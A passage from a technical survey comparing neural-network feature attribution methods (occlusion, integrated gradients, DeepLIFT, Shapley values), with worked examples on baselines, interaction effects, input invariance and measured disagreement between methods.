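Their example of a scene classifier shows how much the double counting can matter. The score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. With all three present, the score is 5. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + 2/3 and the desk and the lamp 2/3 each. Occlusion gives the book 5 and the other two objects 2 each, for a total of 9.

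It is less obvious that the shares should depend on the exponents. A box with height x1 and a square base of width x2 has volume x1·x2². Integrated gradients gives one third of the volume to the height and two thirds to the width, which seems reasonable because the width sets two of the box's three dimensions. But if the second feature is the area of the base instead of its width, the formula becomes a plain product and each feature gets half. The Shapley value gives each feature half in both cases. Changing the units from metres to feet doesn't affect integrated gradients, but replacing a width with an area, or an income with its logarithm, does.

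### Taylor interactions

The rule for products matters because many functions are sums of such terms. A Taylor expansion writes a smooth function as its value at the baseline plus products of powers of the features' distances from the baseline. Deng and colleagues call the terms that contain a single feature independent effects and those that contain several features interaction effects. A group's joint effect is the sum of all the terms that contain exactly the features in that group. Deng and colleagues prove that this sum equals the Harsanyi dividend from game theory, which for two features is the joint effect defined above.

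With a different baseline, the terms change too. For x1·x2² at (2, 2) with baseline (1, 1), let u and v be the distances of x1 and x2 from the baseline, both of which are 1. The function becomes

(1 + u)(1 + v)² = 1 + u + 2v + v² + 2uv + uv²

Of the total increase of 7, x1 alone produces 1, x2 alone produces 3, and the joint effect is the remaining 3 (2 from the 2uv term and 1 from the uv² term). Integrated gradients gives x1 half of 2uv and one third of uv², so x1 gets 1 + 1 + 1/3 = 7/3. The Shapley value gives x1 half of the whole joint effect, so x1 gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. These two results are close, but with a baseline of zero, x1 gets 8/3 from integrated gradients and 4 from the Shapley value.

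Deng and colleagues argue that fourteen attribution methods all add up such terms and differ only in how much of each term they give to each feature. Gradient × input includes interactions, although they describe it as using only a first-order term and ignoring them. The gradient in that first-order term belongs to an expansion around the input instead of the baseline. For a term T = x1^a·x2^b, the method gives a·T to x1 and b·T to x2, so it usually counts the interaction too often.

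ReLU networks pose a larger problem because a Taylor expansion requires a smooth function. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not strictly apply to ReLUs. In the smoke detector example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is exactly x1 + x2 near the baseline, so the expansion there has no interaction term and gives an output of 2 at (1, 1), while the actual output is 1. The joint effect of −1 comes from a kink that the expansion does not capture. The rules for occlusion and the Shapley value still hold, because they depend only on the outputs for different combinations of inputs. For integrated gradients on a ReLU network, the exponent rule is a guide to how the method behaves on a smoothed version of the network.

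Deng and colleagues tested their formulas for seven methods, including occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value, by comparing the results with scores computed directly on models for MNIST digits. The error was at most 0.16 per cent on polynomials and 2.69 per cent on a small network with sigmoids. They used only terms with one or two factors and created each baseline by adding random noise to the input. If the noise is small, this is an easy test, because a short expansion is most accurate close to its starting point, and a baseline such as a black image may be much further from the input.

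They also propose three principles for a faithful attribution:

- It should account for nearly all of the output.
- It should not give any part of an effect to features that aren't involved in it.
- It should distribute each effect exactly once.

Integrated gradients, the Shapley value and both DeepLIFT rules satisfy the principles. Occlusion fails the third because it credits each feature involved in a joint effect with the whole effect. This counts against occlusion only if its scores are supposed to divide the output among the features. Deng and colleagues themselves say that satisfying the principles does not make a method ideal.

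They suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better than integrated gradients, which they say usually gives more of a joint effect to brighter pixels. Under the exponent rule, the shares of a single term don't depend on the pixels' values, but the brighter pixel can get more when several terms are added. For (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1), the joint effect is 18, and integrated gradients gives 10 to the brighter pixel and 8 to the other, while the Shapley value gives 9 to each. The minimum is a counterexample, since integrated gradients gives its whole joint effect to the darker pixel.

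### What the rule implies for DeepLIFT

According to Deng and colleagues, Rescale splits each interaction among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, as integrated gradients does. RevealCancel gives half of an interaction to the inputs that push a unit up and half to those that push it down, then splits each half in proportion to the exponents. If all the inputs in an interaction push the same way, RevealCancel splits it as Rescale does.

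Deng and colleagues prove their theorems for one layer at a time, with the previous layer's units as the inputs. For a single layer, this agrees with the earlier result that Rescale equals integrated gradients when only one nonlinear unit changes slope. A rule that holds for each layer may not hold for the whole network, so they left the backpropagation methods out of their numerical test.

A rule can satisfy all three principles in every layer and still violate them for the network as a whole. For example, suppose a final layer subtracts the output of g from the output of f. Since f and g compute the same function, the combined network always outputs 0. Rescale nevertheless gives it the scores (1.5, −0.5) − (2, −1) = (−0.5, 0.5). These add up to 0, so completeness holds, but each input gets a nonzero score even though neither has any effect.

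RevealCancel matches the Shapley values for the smoke detectors and the minimum, which fits Shrikumar and colleagues' description of DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values. The approximation can fail within a single unit. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1), both inputs push the unit up, so RevealCancel puts them in one group and gives the same scores as Rescale, 4/3 and 2/3, while the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5.

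### When integrated gradients equals the Shapley value

Comparing integrated gradients with Shapley values requires a definition of what an absent feature is. Sarpong and Commey describe several, including averages over the training data, and point out that these versions generally disagree with one another when features are correlated. The closest counterpart to integrated gradients is Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi define in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). It sets each absent feature to its value in one fixed baseline. With two features, the score of x1 is

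A1 = ½ [f(x1, x2) − f(x′1, x2)] + ½ [f(x1, x′2) − f(x′1, x′2)]

The first bracket is the occlusion score, and the second is the effect of adding x1 to the baseline. With more features, the average covers every group of other features that may already be present.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, worked out when the two methods agree on models that statisticians fit to tabular data. The methods agree on additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own function, so there are no joint effects. They also agree on plain products such as x1·x2·x3, and on sums of these two kinds of function, for any baseline.

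There is an intuitive reason for the result on products. At a fraction α of the way along the line, every feature is a mixture of α parts actual value and 1 − α parts baseline. Multiplying out the mixtures gives an average over all combinations of present and absent features, as if each feature were present with probability α. For one feature of a model with n features, a combination in which k of the others are present gets the weight

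∫₀¹ α^k · (1 − α)^(n−1−k) dα = k!·(n − 1 − k)!/n!

This is the same weight it has in the average over orders. The argument fails if a feature appears squared, because squaring a mixture gives a different result from mixing the squares.

Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley therefore differ on x1·x2². They also differ on max(x1, x2), which Feng and colleagues consider important because it arises naturally in ReLU networks. At (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (0, 3) and Baseline Shapley gives (0.5, 2.5). The paper says that x1 gets its full value whenever x1 + x2 is positive, but the condition should be x1 > x2, because otherwise the scores would not sum to the change in output. On the small network, the two methods happen to agree at (3, 1), but at (4, 1) integrated gradients gives about (2.67, −0.67) and Baseline Shapley gives (2.5, −0.5).

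Feng and colleagues then asked whether fitting a network adds to the differences between the methods. They generated 10,000 noisy data points from an additive formula with five features, fitted ReLU networks to them, and compared the methods at 100 points. The methods agreed exactly on the formula itself but differed slightly on the fitted networks, because a network's errors in approximating the formula can contain joint effects. A second formula had eight features and several kinds of interaction, including a product, a maximum and the term 0.5·x3·x4². The methods already disagreed on this formula, and fitting a network did not increase the differences much.

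They conclude that the differences are modest and that the choice between methods can be based on convenience. They recommend Baseline Shapley for tabular data, since it also works on decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Their evidence supports this for small tables but does not extend to images. They simulated at most eight features, all independent, and the baseline lay in the middle of the data, so no input was far from it. In the x1·x2² example, moving the baseline closer to the input removed most of the disagreement.

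The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. With eight features, there are only 256 combinations to evaluate. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100 × 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so evaluating even a single order of the features would take 10,000 runs of the network, far more than integrated gradients needs.

### Why no set of scores predicts every removal

A user may hope for scores that work for groups as well as for single features, so that adding up the scores of any group predicts what removing the group would do. Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it for a given n if, for every group of n features,

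sum of the group's scores = f(x) − f(x with the group set to the baseline)

Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition. If n is the total number of features, the property is completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies.

Ancona and colleagues prove that neither of these methods can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n on a nonlinear model, and nor can gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation or DeepLIFT with Rescale. The smoke detector example is enough to show why. Removing x1 changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires a score of 0 for x1, and likewise for x2. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1. No two numbers meet all three requirements. The proof relies only on each feature getting a single number, so it also applies to RevealCancel, the Shapley value and any other method that scores features this way.

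The statement about nonlinear models is slightly too strong. The function x1² + x2² is nonlinear, but its inputs have no joint effect, and occlusion and integrated gradients both satisfy Sensitivity-n on it for every n. Joint effects are what make it impossible for any set of scores to satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, and testing inputs in pairs may not reveal them. For example, if any one of three smoke detectors is enough to set off an alarm, removing one or two changes nothing, and the conflict appears only when all three are removed.

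Ancona and colleagues tested integrated gradients and occlusion on a network that reads handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion did not. They then deleted pixels in order of their scores. Following the occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following integrated gradients changed it more. This is probably because no single pixel in the middle matters much while its neighbours are in place, but deleting many of them removes the evidence for a hole. Ancona and colleagues conclude that occlusion better describes features in isolation and that integrated gradients better captures their combined effect.

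To predict the effect of removing any set of features, the scores would have to list joint effects separately. Deng and colleagues decompose the output into its value at the baseline, the effect of each feature alone, and the joint effect of every group of features. Removing some features takes away exactly the terms that involve them, so the remaining terms add up to the new output. But a model with ten features can have 1,013 joint effects in addition to the ten individual ones, and the number roughly doubles with each further feature.

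## What counts as an absent feature: choosing the baseline

So far, the baseline for the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) has always been (0, 0). Other baselines give the input (3, 1) other scores:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT, Rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
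| (3, 0) | 2 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

With either (0, 1) or (3, 0) as the baseline, only one feature differs from the input. There is no joint effect to divide between features, so all three methods give that feature the whole change in the output.

The rows differ because an attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the one it gives for the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the question. If the baseline is (0, 1), x2 can't be part of the answer, since it is 1 in both inputs. A reply in the mailing-list thread *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT* recommends keeping the properties you don't care about and scrambling the ones you do. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* gives the example of someone who has been refused a loan. They can't change their age, so a useful baseline has the same age and differs only in things they could change.

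### Features that match the baseline

On a linear model, all three methods multiply a feature's weight by its difference from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores zero whatever its weight. The same paper fits a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease will progress in a year. The weight is 399 for body mass index and 4.9 for blood pressure. If the baseline is the average patient, body mass index scores zero for a patient whose body mass index is average, and blood pressure scores higher if it is even slightly above average.

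Even in a nonlinear network, all three methods give a score of zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. Occlusion replaces the feature with the value it already has, while integrated gradients and DeepLIFT multiply by the difference between the feature and its baseline, which is zero. A score of zero can therefore mean that the network ignores the feature or that the feature matches the baseline, and the score alone doesn't show which. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected to a comparison of attribution maps from trained and untrained networks because it included pixels whose scores were zero due to the choice of baseline.

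### Images

The most familiar problem case is a dark object on a black baseline. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, a classifier for photographs. For a picture of a killer whale, the map left out the black parts of the whale, even though those pixels weren't missing from the picture. Any single-colour baseline causes the same problem for objects of that colour. Sturmfels et al. point out that this happens because the baseline defines which pixel values count as missing, and nobody wants a method to highlight missing pixels.

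They and others have tried several alternatives, each with its own assumption about absence:

| Baseline | What counts as absence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | Black objects score zero |
| Mid-grey | Medium brightness | Grey objects score zero |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | No fine detail | Smooth areas score little |
| Farthest possible value for each pixel | The opposite of what is there | Contains a lot of information about the photograph |
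| Random noise | Every value equally likely, each pixel independent of the others | Some pixels match the input by chance |
| Another photograph | A different scene | The other scene can show up in the map |

The mailing-list thread on DeepLIFT describes two baselines for a classifier of small colour photographs. With a blurred baseline, the outlines of objects stood out. With a black one, the maps were more confusing, possibly because the network also used colour. Blurring removes edges but keeps most of the colour, while black removes both, so neither result is wrong. When the baseline is another photograph, its shapes can appear in the map. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) report this problem in *GANMEX* for some of their maps explaining a classifier of apples and oranges.

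Sturmfels and colleagues also compared baselines by a deletion test. They scored the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, deleted the highest-scoring ones and recorded how fast the class score fell. Attributions averaged over baselines from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline's result depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. It did as well as those two when the test blurred the pixels, but less well when the test used the mean colour. When they instead deleted one box around the centre of each attribution map, all the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because photographers tend to put the object in the middle.

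Sturmfels and colleagues don't name a best baseline, and their results don't support one. The DeepLIFT software documentation also calls the search for optimal references "still an open problem".

### Text, tables and DNA

A language network turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a common baseline sets all of these numbers to zero. This is simple, but no word has this embedding, and training doesn't necessarily make it neutral. A padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a common length, is in the vocabulary, but software usually makes the network ignore padding, so the network may respond oddly when it has to process it. Models such as BERT also have a mask token, which stands for a hidden word during training and so comes closest to representing an unknown word. However, BERT was trained on texts with only a minority of tokens masked, so a text made up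 entirely of masks is unlike its training data, and many language models have no mask token. Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as another possible baseline, which would suit a question about wording rather than content.

In tables, zero can be a meaningful value, which can make it a misleading baseline even though it is the obvious choice. Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zero, a patient's blood sugar of zero would get a score of zero, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) observes that a yes-or-no feature coded 0 for "no" never gets any credit, even if the "no" determined the prediction. Setting each feature's baseline as far as possible from its actual value would avoid this, but the user would then have no control over the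 output with which the prediction is compared. The paper therefore argues for a neutral baseline instead of one that represents missing features.

A zero baseline also makes the scores depend on how categories are coded, which is arbitrary. If a linear model codes men as 0 and women as 1, only women get a nonzero score for sex. If the codes are swapped, only men do. With the mean as the baseline, the score is the same under either code, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes. Swapping the codes changes the sign of both the weight and the difference from the mean, so their product stays the same. But the mean may describe an impossible person, such as one who is 0.5 female and has 1.7 children. Feng and colleagues warn that neither zero nor the mean is always a good choice.

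For DNA, one option is to fill every position with the background frequencies of the four bases, for example 0.3 for A. This treats absence as not knowing which base is there, but no real sequence looks like this, since each position holds exactly one base. The other common option is to shuffle the input sequence. SHAP's *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* uses dinucleotide shuffling, which rearranges the sequence while keeping the count of each pair of neighbouring bases. This assumes that only the arrangement of bases matters, not their composition. That suits a search for motifs, which shuffling usually destroys. But if the network partly relies on how much G and C a sequence contains, the scores won't show it, because the shuffled copies contain the same amount.

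A shuffled copy of the input sequence often has the same base as the original at a given position, so the difference there is zero. Averaging over several shuffles reduces the effect of these chance matches. The *deep_lift_shap* function in tangermeme, a genomics software library, uses 20 shuffles by default.

### Averaging over many baselines

With any of the three methods, the user can compute scores against multiple baselines and average them. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) treats this averaging as one scheme that extends integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Shapley values.

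Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, apply the idea to integrated gradients and call the result expected gradients:

Ai = average of (xi − x′i) · ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′))

The average runs over baselines x′ from the training data and over all values of α from 0 to 1. Each sample uses one random baseline and one random α, so it requires computing only one gradient rather than a full integral for each baseline. But Sturmfels and colleagues found that, with the same number of samples, the sum of the scores was further from its required total than with ordinary integrated gradients.

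DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT once for each reference and averages the scores, so tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* presents it as an extension of DeepLIFT to several references. The averaged scores still depend on how the network is built, because each set of scores comes from DeepLIFT's rules. For occlusion, the user tries several replacements for each part of the input and averages the outputs, as Zintgraf and colleagues did with image patches.

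For expected gradients and DeepSHAP, the scores add up to

f(x) − average of f(x′)

because each baseline's scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The question becomes why this output differs from the average output. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the same choice for Shapley values, where the total can start from the output at one other input or from the average output. Occlusion still doesn't satisfy completeness when it averages over replacements.

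Averaging the scores over many baselines can give different results from using the average baseline. Take f = x1·x2 at (1, 1), with two equally common baselines, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 for the first baseline and 0 for the second, so each feature averages 0.25, totaling 0.5. The average of the two baselines is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25. With that baseline, each feature scores 0.375, totaling 0.75.

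For a linear model, the two procedures agree. The averaged score is ai · (xi − μi), where ai is the feature's weight and μi is its mean, and *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the same formula for Shapley values. Averaging therefore only partly solves the problem that features matching the baseline score zero. Black pixels can now get nonzero scores, but in a linear model a pixel of average brightness still scores zero, because its scores against brighter and darker baselines cancel.

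The problem is worse if the baselines are noisy copies of the input, a common choice according to the Taylor paper. The mean of these copies is the input, so in a linear model the average score of every feature is zero. Using these baselines compares the photograph with slightly disturbed versions of itself, which has little to do with whether an object is present.

Erion and colleagues report that expected gradients beat integrated gradients across 18 benchmark measures, with a p-value of 0.00007. They used synthetic data with correlated features, and each measure involves keeping or removing features in order of their attribution scores. Expected gradients did better on 17 of the 18 measures, but often only slightly, such as 3.731 against 3.667. The p-value is valid only if the measures are independent, but they are variations on one test with the same kind of data. The result suggests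 a small, consistent advantage on these data, with less certainty than the p-value implies.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for weighting all baselines equally, even those that are poor comparisons for the input, and proposes weights that depend on the input. The scores then add up to f(x) minus a weighted average of the baseline outputs. Because this average differs between inputs, their scores are harder to compare.

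### Why an apple and not an orange

A user may want to know why the network predicted one class rather than a specific alternative. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "apple rather than orange" should concern colour, while an explanation of "apple rather than banana" could concern shape.

An older approach explains the difference between the two class scores and keeps a black baseline. Shih and colleagues argue that this achieves little. As a photograph of an apple brightens from black, the score for "orange" stays close to zero throughout, so subtracting it leaves nearly the same map as for "apple" alone. They change the baseline instead. Their method, GANMEX, looks for an image x̃ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

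distance between x and x̃ − log R(x̃) − log S(x̃)

Here R is the probability that x̃ is a realistic image, and S is the probability that the classifier gives to the rival class. The baseline should thus be close to the input, look real and be classified as an orange. It comes from a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The classifier being explained is used in the training but stays fixed. For a handwritten 0 with 6 as the rival, the baseline keeps the curve that the digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

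Shih and colleagues tested integrated gradients with this baseline on images made by pasting objects onto scenes, with every combination of object and scene as its own class. If two classes share the scene, the scores should be concentrated on the object, and if they share the object, on the scene. The table shows the average absolute score per pixel in the part the classes share, divided by the average in the part where they differ, so lower is better. In this test, expected gradients used baselines from the rival class only.

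| Baseline | Objects differ | Scenes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Expected gradients | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both columns, but when only the scene differed, its scores were still slightly higher on the shared object than on the scene. The test's design also favours GANMEX. Wherever the generator leaves the photograph unchanged, the difference from the baseline is zero, so the score is too. A generator that edits only the right region will therefore do well almost regardless of what the classifier does there.

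Shih and colleagues checked for this with a generator trained without the classifier. It produced similar baselines, but when they randomised the classifier's weights, the resulting maps hardly changed, while the GANMEX maps did. The maps from the other generator therefore mostly reflected the images. Shih and colleagues also used GANMEX baselines with DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and occlusion, and report similar improvements. GANMEX needs a new generator for every classifier, and they found that the generator's quality depended on the number of classes, the number of images per class and the size of the images.

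### Inputs unlike the training data

Many baselines are themselves off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike anything in the training data. The three methods also differ in which other inputs they give to the network:

- Occlusion runs it on the input with one part replaced, such as a photograph with a grey square on it.
- Integrated gradients runs it on every blend between baseline and input. Even if both are real photographs, the points in between are double exposures.
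- DeepLIFT runs it on the baseline only. If that is a real example, the network never sees an artificial input, although the RevealCancel rule does compute what single units would have done if only some of their inputs had changed.

Even with a realistic baseline, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and occlusion can give scores that depend on behavior the training data didn't determine. Suppose two thermometers in the same room always agree, so their readings x1 and x2 are equal throughout the training data. Three networks that compute x1, x2 and 2·x1 − x2 then have the same outputs on all of it. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), all three methods give these networks the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) respectively. The scores differ even though the baseline, the input and every point on the line between them satisfy x1 = x2, as the training data does. This is because the score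 for x1 alone depends on how the network would respond if one reading changed and the other didn't, and the training data contains no such cases.

These scores accurately describe three different functions, but they mislead a user who takes them to describe how the networks behave on real rooms, where the three networks are indistinguishable.

There is good evidence that the choice of replacement matters, but little that isolates the effect of unrealistic replacements, so it is hard to establish how much they distort scores on real networks. Zintgraf and colleagues got more concentrated maps when they filled patches with plausible content, and realistic baselines improved the scores in the GANMEX study. But plausible filling changes what a score means, and the GANMEX baselines were also closer to the input and specific to a class. Deletion tests have the same difficulty. Sturmfels and colleagues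 cite the objection that when a network does worse on an altered image, it is unclear whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the image. They add that integrated gradients itself relies on such images.

### Realistic replacements change the question

One response is to replace an absent feature only with values that fit the remaining features. Zintgraf and colleagues did this by sampling image patches to match the pixels around them. Occlusion then gives both thermometers a score of zero in all three networks, because the removed reading can be recovered from the other one. The scores therefore no longer show which thermometer the network uses.

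*The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows that Shapley values with such replacements can credit features that the model never uses. In one example, the model outputs y² and doesn't use a second feature, x. Nearly all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. In that case, x and y each receive a score of 11.25, because x = 5 implies y = 5. The paper's diabetes model doesn't use seven of its ten features, yet all seven received nonzero scores.

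Such scores could badly mislead an auditor who checks whether a model uses an applicant's sex. They are reasonable for measuring what each feature reveals about the likely prediction, but they are difficult to estimate. If every value in a patient's record is unique in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all the features receive equal scores. The paper addresses this by treating nearby values as matches, but the scores then depend on the definition of "nearby".

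### Shifting the input

Sometimes the same baseline stands for different things because the data have been encoded differently. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this with two classifiers of handwritten digits. The first receives pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second receives the same images with a constant m = −1 added to every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. It has the same weights w, but its first-layer biases are b − w·m instead of b. Each first-layer unit then computes

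w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b

which is exactly what it computes in the first network. All later values, the outputs and the gradients are therefore the same too. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should also be the same, a requirement they call input invariance. They tried the constant shift and one that added a checkerboard pattern:

| Attribution | Constant shift | Checkerboard shift |
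|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Changes | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Unchanged | Changes |

Kindermans and colleagues define the black baseline as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it moves from 0 to −1 along with the images. They then drew a cat and calculated a shift that would make it appear in the attributions for one digit, keeping the shift small enough for the digit to remain visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient × input and from integrated gradients with either baseline.

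The natural reply is that the baseline should shift too. Zero is a black image in the first network and a white one in the second, so the two maps compare the input with different images. If the user also adds m to the baseline, x − x′ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so integrated gradients returns the original scores. The same is true of DeepLIFT and occlusion, because every unit has the same value as before. This also works for the checkerboard and the cat, since the shift can differ from pixel to pixel. Affine scale invariance also applies a change of units to both the input and the baseline. For example, a baseline of 0 °C becomes 32 °F rather than 0 °F.

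This reply seems mathematically right, but it requires the user to know how the data were encoded, and many people accept the default baseline of zero. Image software often subtracts the average colour from a photograph before passing it to the network. A baseline of zero is then a uniform picture in that average colour, although the user may think it is black.

### A resting heartbeat as the baseline

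*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) deals with a shift in time instead of a shift in values. The network in the paper infers a person's physical activity from a recording of the heart's electrical signal. Cardiologists compare a recording with one made at rest, so the researchers use a resting recording as the baseline for integrated gradients. A baseline of zero would represent a heart with no electrical signal.

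However, the two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat. A peak in one may then coincide with a flat stretch in the other, and the difference between them reflects the starting times more than the activity. To avoid this, Getnet and colleagues shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat. At each shift, they multiply the two recordings point by point and add up the products, and they keep the shift where the sum has the largest absolute value. Shifting can't align every beat if the heart is beating faster than at rest, because the beats are then closer together.

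The highest reported scores fell on the P and T waves, the smaller bumps before and after the main spike of each heartbeat. The alignment may be partly responsible. The sum of products tends to be largest when the tall spikes coincide, and if they are similar in height, the input differs little from the baseline there. The spikes would then score low even if the network relied on them heavily.

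## How far the methods disagree on trained networks

One can trace every disagreement between the methods by hand in a network with two inputs and three ReLUs. Trained networks can have thousands of inputs, so researchers measure the disagreement instead, and the amount they find depends heavily on the metric they use.

### Predicting the effect of removing features

Ancona and colleagues proved that no method they studied can predict the effect of removing every possible group of features from a nonlinear network. They then measured how close each method comes. For one input and one group size n, their test has four steps:

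1. Draw 100 random groups of n features.
2. Set each group to zero and record how much the output changes.
3. Add up the attributions of the features in each group.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the 100 sums and the 100 changes. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

They varied n from one feature to about 80 per cent of all features and averaged the correlations over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The networks included several classifiers of handwritten digits, a small classifier of colour photographs, and Inception V3, a much larger one. Two more networks, a shallow one and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates), classified film reviews.

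Occlusion of one feature at a time predicts the effect of removing a single feature perfectly, because its scores are those effects. When features were removed in groups, the correlation between its scores and the effect of removal fell steadily in every experiment as the groups grew. Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for larger groups. This fits their deletion test on a handwritten zero, where integrated gradients overtook occlusion after about 20 pixels were removed.

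Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule performed almost identically, except on the LSTM, whose gates multiply signals. Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT is usually a good, faster approximation of integrated gradients. The test compares the methods with the network's output rather than with each other, and two sets of scores that each have a correlation of 0.9 with the output changes may have a correlation of only 0.62 with each other. But two very different sets of scores would be unlikely to perform alike on so many networks and group sizes.

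On the shallow review classifier, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every group size. Ancona and colleagues infer that this network is nearly linear, so that each word contributes independently of the others. Inception V3 was at the other extreme. On that network, the gradient-based methods, which Ancona and colleagues take to include DeepLIFT, often failed to predict even whether removing features would raise or lower the score. How far the methods disagree therefore depends partly on the network, and a comparison on a simple model may make them look more interchangeable than they are.

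The test uses correlation, which ignores scale, so doubling all of a method's scores would not change its result. The results also may not carry over to connected patches, such as a wheel or a face, because the random groups consist of pixels scattered across the image.

### Counting shared features

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared methods directly in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, 21 of whom had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. All but one said that score sizes are not comparable across methods. They look instead at which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign.

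Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods score five facts about a loan applicant:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 5 | 4 |
| Debt | −4 | −5 |
| Age | 3 | −3 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 |
| Rent | 1 | 1 |

If we rank the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, and take the top three, the measures are as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
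|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two full rankings | 0.9 |
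| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.9 |

The same two explanations thus agree perfectly or not at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues tested six methods, including integrated gradients but not DeepLIFT or occlusion. The other five were the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input) and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values). The researchers ran integrated gradients with at least 400 steps, so numerical error is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

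Their first dataset describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. The models predict whether COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that judges use, rated a defendant as high-risk. On a neural network trained for this task, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Agreement on the top five features was somewhat higher, but two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three. Feature agreement therefore can't fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71.

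The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and more still on an LSTM that sorts news items by topic. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words in each news item and found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They interpret this as disagreement about more than 90 per cent of the top features, which overstates the difference. If two methods list the same 11 words but one moves the last word to the front, every word changes position and rank agreement drops to 0. An average item has about 44 words, so random rankings would score about 0.02.

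On the COMPAS data, integrated gradients consistently agreed strongly with gradient × input and consistently disagreed with the gradient. The disagreement is expected from the earlier linear model of two investments, where the ranking by gradient was the reverse of the ranking by contribution.

For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with how finely one divides the image, but the two comparisons also involve different methods, so either difference could explain the gap.

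### How people choose between conflicting scores

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68 per cent of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. According to the paper's appendix, Krishna's team had picked for each pair the defendant on whom the two rankings agreed most.

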